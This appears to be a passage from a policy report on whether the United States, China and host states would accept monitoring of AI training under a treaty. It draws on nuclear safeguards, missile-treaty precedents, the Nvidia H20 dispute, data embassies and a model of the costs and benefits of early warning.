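Article 1.b of that version lets the United States exclude any activity, place or information that it decides, at its "sole discretion", has direct national security significance. Powell wrote that the country would keep undeclared nuclear material and activities, including some at sites in its civil programme, and that the agency knew and accepted this. In 2006, Congress stated in the U.S. Code's *Findings* on the protocol that the United States will neither allow inspection of such places nor declare any information about them.

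Other American rules limit what the agency can collect at the sites it does visit:

- The agency may not take environmental samples until the president has determined that doing so would help it detect secret programmes in states without nuclear weapons, and would not expose national security information. The U.S. Code applies this test to sampling over a wide area, and its section on *location-specific environmental sampling* applies it to sampling at a single site.
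- American officials must accompany inspectors at all times, under the U.S. Code's *Protection of National Security Information and Activities*. The president must also have the risk of exposure reassessed at least every five years.
- Under the original safeguards agreement, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, the United States gives the agency a list of eligible facilities and can add or remove facilities as it sees fit.

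This is evidence that Washington will accept international inspectors to persuade other countries to do the same, but it is weaker evidence that Washington would accept them as a check on itself. The United States is known to have nuclear weapons, so excluding a building does not defeat the purpose of inspecting the rest. But an AI treaty that limited American training runs would be worth little to China if Washington could exclude any data centre it chose.

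The exclusion would also be much harder to confine for AI than for nuclear facilities. Weapons laboratories and civilian power reactors are separate places, but one cluster of AI chips can serve commercial customers and an intelligence agency on the same day. Under Article 1.b as worded, a single classified contract might be enough to close a data centre to inspectors. The United States would probably ask for such an exclusion, and other states with military AI programmes would then want one too.

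The United States has accepted more intrusive monitoring when Moscow accepted the same. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, Soviet inspectors kept a permanent watch at the gates of a rocket plant in Magna, Utah, while Americans watched a missile plant at Votkinsk. Under the 1991 START treaty, each side gave the other recordings of telemetry, the measurements a missile transmits to the ground, from its flight tests. With limited exceptions, neither side could encrypt those transmissions. The two governments exchanged the data directly, without an international custodian.

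These missile treaties show that the United States is willing to negotiate over the secrecy of its military technology. They covered a few types of weapon that two governments held in similar numbers, and the data included no private customers' messages. Still, they suggest that the United States would find it easier to exchange AI monitoring data with China than to deposit it with an international body.

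### What Washington has said about AI

American officials have opposed international control of AI in general terms. Axios (2025) reported that Michael Kratsios ruled out both centralised control and "global governance of AI" in his September 2025 UN speech. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* interpreted this as a rejection of any international oversight.

Kratsios repeated the point in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he said that AI governance must serve the needs of particular people and so "must be local". AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) also quotes him warning against "bureaucracies and centralised control".

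Part of the objection concerns the reason for having a treaty. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* reports that Kratsios called existential risk an "ideological fixation". A government that doubts the danger has little reason to give up secrets to reduce it. He also said the United States wanted to help its partners build "sovereign AI ecosystems" on American infrastructure, which would leave American companies inside many other countries' data centres.

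Brookings notes that the United States nonetheless joined China and others in endorsing the Delhi Declaration at the end of the summit, after refusing to sign the equivalent statement in Paris a year earlier. Washington can therefore reject global governance and still sign a nonbinding text. None of these statements mentions custody of monitoring data. They are strong evidence that the United States would refuse an international archive, at least under this administration, but they do not bear on a bilateral exchange or on records that stay in the United States.

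On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for each company, according to the Associated Press. The six were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

The companies appear willing to let an outsider examine at least some of their safety practices. But an auditor who reports within the United States raises none of the sovereignty questions that a foreign inspector would. The government and the companies might later agree to have these auditors also keep treaty records, just as the chemical weapons annex lets a national authority store some documents. China would then have to trust an auditor chosen under an American arrangement.

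### China's statements on sovereignty

China speaks much more favourably about international AI governance. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supports discussions at the UN on an international institution for AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, which China offered to host in Shanghai. The stated aims were mainly cooperation, shared development and common rules, and China did not propose letting inspectors into data centres.

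The 2023 initiative also says that states should respect one another's sovereignty and obey local law when they supply AI abroad. It opposes using AI to interfere in other countries' affairs. A government could cite these principles to support a treaty that treated all members equally, or to oppose a foreign sensor in a Chinese building. China's support for a UN body does not imply that it consents to monitoring by one.

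Article 36 of China's Data Security Law of 2021 bars companies and individuals from giving data stored in mainland China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. The authorities must handle foreign requests in accordance with China's treaties, or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. An AI verifier would not be a court or a police force, so the article might not apply to it. But it suggests that Beijing would want a treaty to specify which records could leave the country, and would want its own officials to approve each transfer.

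China has accepted some outside custody. It hosts test ban stations that send data to Vienna, although they sent none from 2018 to 2019, and OPCW inspectors visit its chemical plants. In 2002 it became the first nuclear-weapon state to bring an Additional Protocol into force. Its version is narrower and mainly covers its nuclear dealings with states that have no nuclear weapons. Like the United States, China has been most willing to accept monitoring that excludes its own military programmes.

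### China's objection to Nvidia's chips

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet and data security, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with American export controls, and the American government had just agreed to let it resume sales to China. The regulator pointed out that American legislators wanted exported chips to have tracking functions, and said that, according to American AI experts, Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It told the company to submit documents about any "backdoor", a hidden way to gain access to the chip.

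Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or remote off switches. The Chinese authorities published no technical evidence that the H20 had either. Two weeks later, Reuters reported that American officials had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of servers containing AI chips, to catch smugglers diverting the chips to China. The report made Chinese suspicions easier to understand, although a tracker hidden in a shipment is different from a backdoor in a chip.

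Security may not have been the only motive. China wants its companies to buy domestic chips from firms such as Huawei, and a public warning about Nvidia encourages them to do so. The regulator's questions were also useful in trade talks with the United States. It is hard to tell how much each motive mattered.

The episode matters for any treaty that would use AI chips to monitor themselves. American companies designed most of the best chips, so a location or metering function in them would put American-designed monitoring inside Chinese data centres. China objected to the possibility of such functions without waiting for proof. Declaring every function openly and letting Chinese engineers examine sample devices might reduce the objection. Even so, neither country would probably rely on monitoring chips made by the other.

 

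### The dialogue between the two governments

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. They set up no way to verify compliance, and neither side gave the other any data.

After a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would open a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Reuters reported. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The governments planned another exchange by November.

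An incident channel carries only what the sender decides to report, so it involves no outside custody. It could still be a useful beginning, because each side could learn how candid the other was by checking its accident reports against any evidence from elsewhere. Nothing announced in September commits either government to letting the other collect records on its territory.

### Who runs data centres outside the United States

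Many smaller host states have already let foreigners operate their most valuable computing facilities. Richardson and colleagues searched for data centre projects in 193 countries and found 775 projects in 123 of them. They used an AI search tool to find public sources during 2024, then reviewed by hand every entry they kept. The projects, both existing and planned, represent about $360 billion of investment.

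The researchers counted a company as an operator if it ran the site or provided its cloud services. They used investment as a rough measure of computing capacity, because few projects publish how many chips they have. The table gives each group's share of the projects and of their value.

| Operator | All projects | All investment | AI projects | AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
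| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | About 0% | 1% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects, but those projects make up almost half of the total value. Among projects with an identified operator, American companies account for about 75% of the value. They account for all of that value in 26 countries, compared with eight for Chinese companies.

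These companies give the American government a jurisdictional hook, a legal basis for giving orders about something abroad. American law can require a company to produce data it controls even if the server is in another country, and China has comparable laws. Richardson and colleagues combine their 48% figure with an estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. On these figures, the American government could have a legal claim over 0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48), or about 76%, of global capacity.

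That figure is rough because more than a third of the investment has no known operator, China reports little about its own facilities, and the data end in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the recent construction. A legal claim is also not the same as control, because a host government can order the same company to refuse and can send police into the building.

The finding weakens the host's claim to exclusive control, and it means the operator could keep treaty records without anyone building a new archive. But if Washington can order the operator to hand over those records, the arrangement puts another country's data in American custody while American sites remain under American control. A host that wanted equal treatment would have good reason to prefer an international custodian.

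Hosts also accepted these operators in return for investment and technology, so their consent to a commercial contract does not show that they would accept monitoring that brings them neither. The closest example of hosts accepting monitoring in exchange for technology is from November 2025, when the US Commerce Department allowed companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to buy tens of thousands of advanced Nvidia chips, provided that they met security and reporting requirements. This suggests that some hosts would accept outside monitoring to get advanced chips, at least while they can't buy equally good ones elsewhere.

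### Data embassies

Some states have gone further and promised not to search another government's servers on their soil. In June 2017 Estonia and Luxembourg signed an agreement on what became known as a data embassy. Estonia keeps backup copies of important state databases, such as its population and land registers, in a data centre in Luxembourg. The government could keep working from these copies if an invasion or cyberattack disabled its systems at home.

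Estonia's server rooms in Luxembourg are not part of a normal embassy. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations does not clearly protect a server room with no diplomats in it, so the two governments wrote the protection into their own agreement. Luxembourg's officials need Estonia's permission to enter, and they may not search the premises or seize the data. This protection closely resembles the inviolability that Austria grants to the test ban organisation's archives.

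Saudi Arabia has proposed something similar on a commercial scale. In April 2025 its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law with three kinds of hub:

- A private hub would be a data centre for a foreign government's own use, under an agreement between the two states.
- An extended hub would be a data centre that a company operates under a foreign state's law, again with that state's agreement.
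- A virtual hub would let a service provider in Saudi Arabia store customers' data under the law of a foreign state that the Saudi government had approved.

The draft was meant to attract foreign customers who would otherwise hesitate to store data under Saudi law. It is evidence of what Saudi Arabia was willing to offer, but weaker evidence than Luxembourg's signed agreement.

Data embassies show that a state can give up its power to search a room on its territory without giving up the territory. But they protect the guest's data from the host, whereas treaty monitoring exposes the host's own activity to outsiders. Luxembourg reveals nothing about itself by storing Estonia's land register, but it would give up much more if Estonian equipment recorded what Luxembourg's companies and ministries were computing.

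Luxembourg's agreement to host Estonian data is most useful as a precedent for a seat state, which would house an archive or a neutral data centre for other countries. It could be a model for a building that held American and Chinese records, but it is little evidence of whether the United States or China would send them there. Estonia also keeps the originals at home and stores only copies in Luxembourg, so it would not lose its records if Luxembourg broke the agreement.

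Saudi-style hubs could even make monitoring harder. An American company might train a large model in an extended hub under American law. If treaty inspectors asked for access, Saudi Arabia might say it had promised not to enter, and the United States might say the building was not on its territory. Nuclear safeguards avoid this gap by covering material on a state's territory and material under its jurisdiction or control anywhere. An AI treaty would need a similar rule and would have to name the state responsible for each hub.

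### Would a leader in AI agree to monitoring?

A state's position in the race for more capable AI may matter more than its legal traditions. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size and allow monitoring of it. The agreement would be meant to warn each side about what the other was doing, and would not limit what either could build.

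In simplified form, a state gains from such an agreement if

*W* > *S* + *L*

where *W* is the value of early warning about its rival, *S* is the value of the surprise it gives up, and *L* is the harm from whatever else the monitoring reveals. A state that is far ahead learns little of urgency from watching a weaker rival, so *W* is small. If its lead could bring a lasting and decisive advantage, *S* is very large. For the state behind, the values are reversed: warning is precious, and it has less of a surprise to protect.

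Daley thinks both would have reason to agree if they expected development to continue, if neither expected a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly, and if the cost of an emergency effort to catch up after a surprise exceeded the benefit of secrecy. He assumes these conditions could hold but does not claim to show that they do.

The two governments' public positions fit the argument fairly well, but they would probably be similar even if neither government had thought about the value of warning. The United States, whose companies have generally led in frontier models, rejects international control, while China supports an international institution. But the Trump administration also distrusts international bodies on many subjects where it has no lead to protect, and China gains influence among developing countries by supporting the UN.

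In 1946 the United States proposed international control and inspection of nuclear energy, even though it was the only country with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union objected, partly because the United States would keep its bombs until the system was working. Terms that preserve a country's lead can therefore make that country favour monitoring and make rivals that are behind refuse it.

A state that is behind may also have more to hide. China has long declined to join American and Russian talks on nuclear arms reductions, saying that its arsenal is much smaller. Secrecy helps a weaker state because its rival cannot be sure how weak it is or where its most important sites are. In AI, records from Chinese data centres could show Washington how many advanced chips China had obtained and which export controls to tighten. For Beijing, *L* could therefore outweigh the benefit of warning.

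*W* may be larger for the United States than the country's lead suggests. American companies publish a great deal about their models and data centres, while Richardson and colleagues found Chinese facilities especially hard to document, so Washington would learn more from reciprocal monitoring than Beijing would. Both governments would also value warning of an accident that could spread across borders, whichever was ahead, and the incident channel of September 2026 suggests they see some benefit in this.

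Better technology would not necessarily make agreement easier. Daley points out that AI can find patterns in monitoring data that its collectors never intended to reveal. Simple compliance reports, combined with satellite images and job advertisements, might expose a laboratory's development schedule. A host must also consider what future systems could extract from data stored today. It may then release less data, which leaves the other side less certain and more inclined to demand further access.

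Daley's main remedy is a requirement he calls filterability, under which monitoring separates the evidence of compliance from everything else and the host can check what the system collected, kept and disclosed. The host would then not have to rely only on the custodian's promise of confidentiality. Daley accepts that nobody has shown filterability to work for frontier AI against a hostile state.

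Governments would still have to make a political choice about how much doubt to tolerate. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States asked for seven. They also disagreed about how inspections would work. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the only category that required intrusive inspection. Washington and Beijing could similarly limit only the AI activities that each can already observe from outside the other's data centres.
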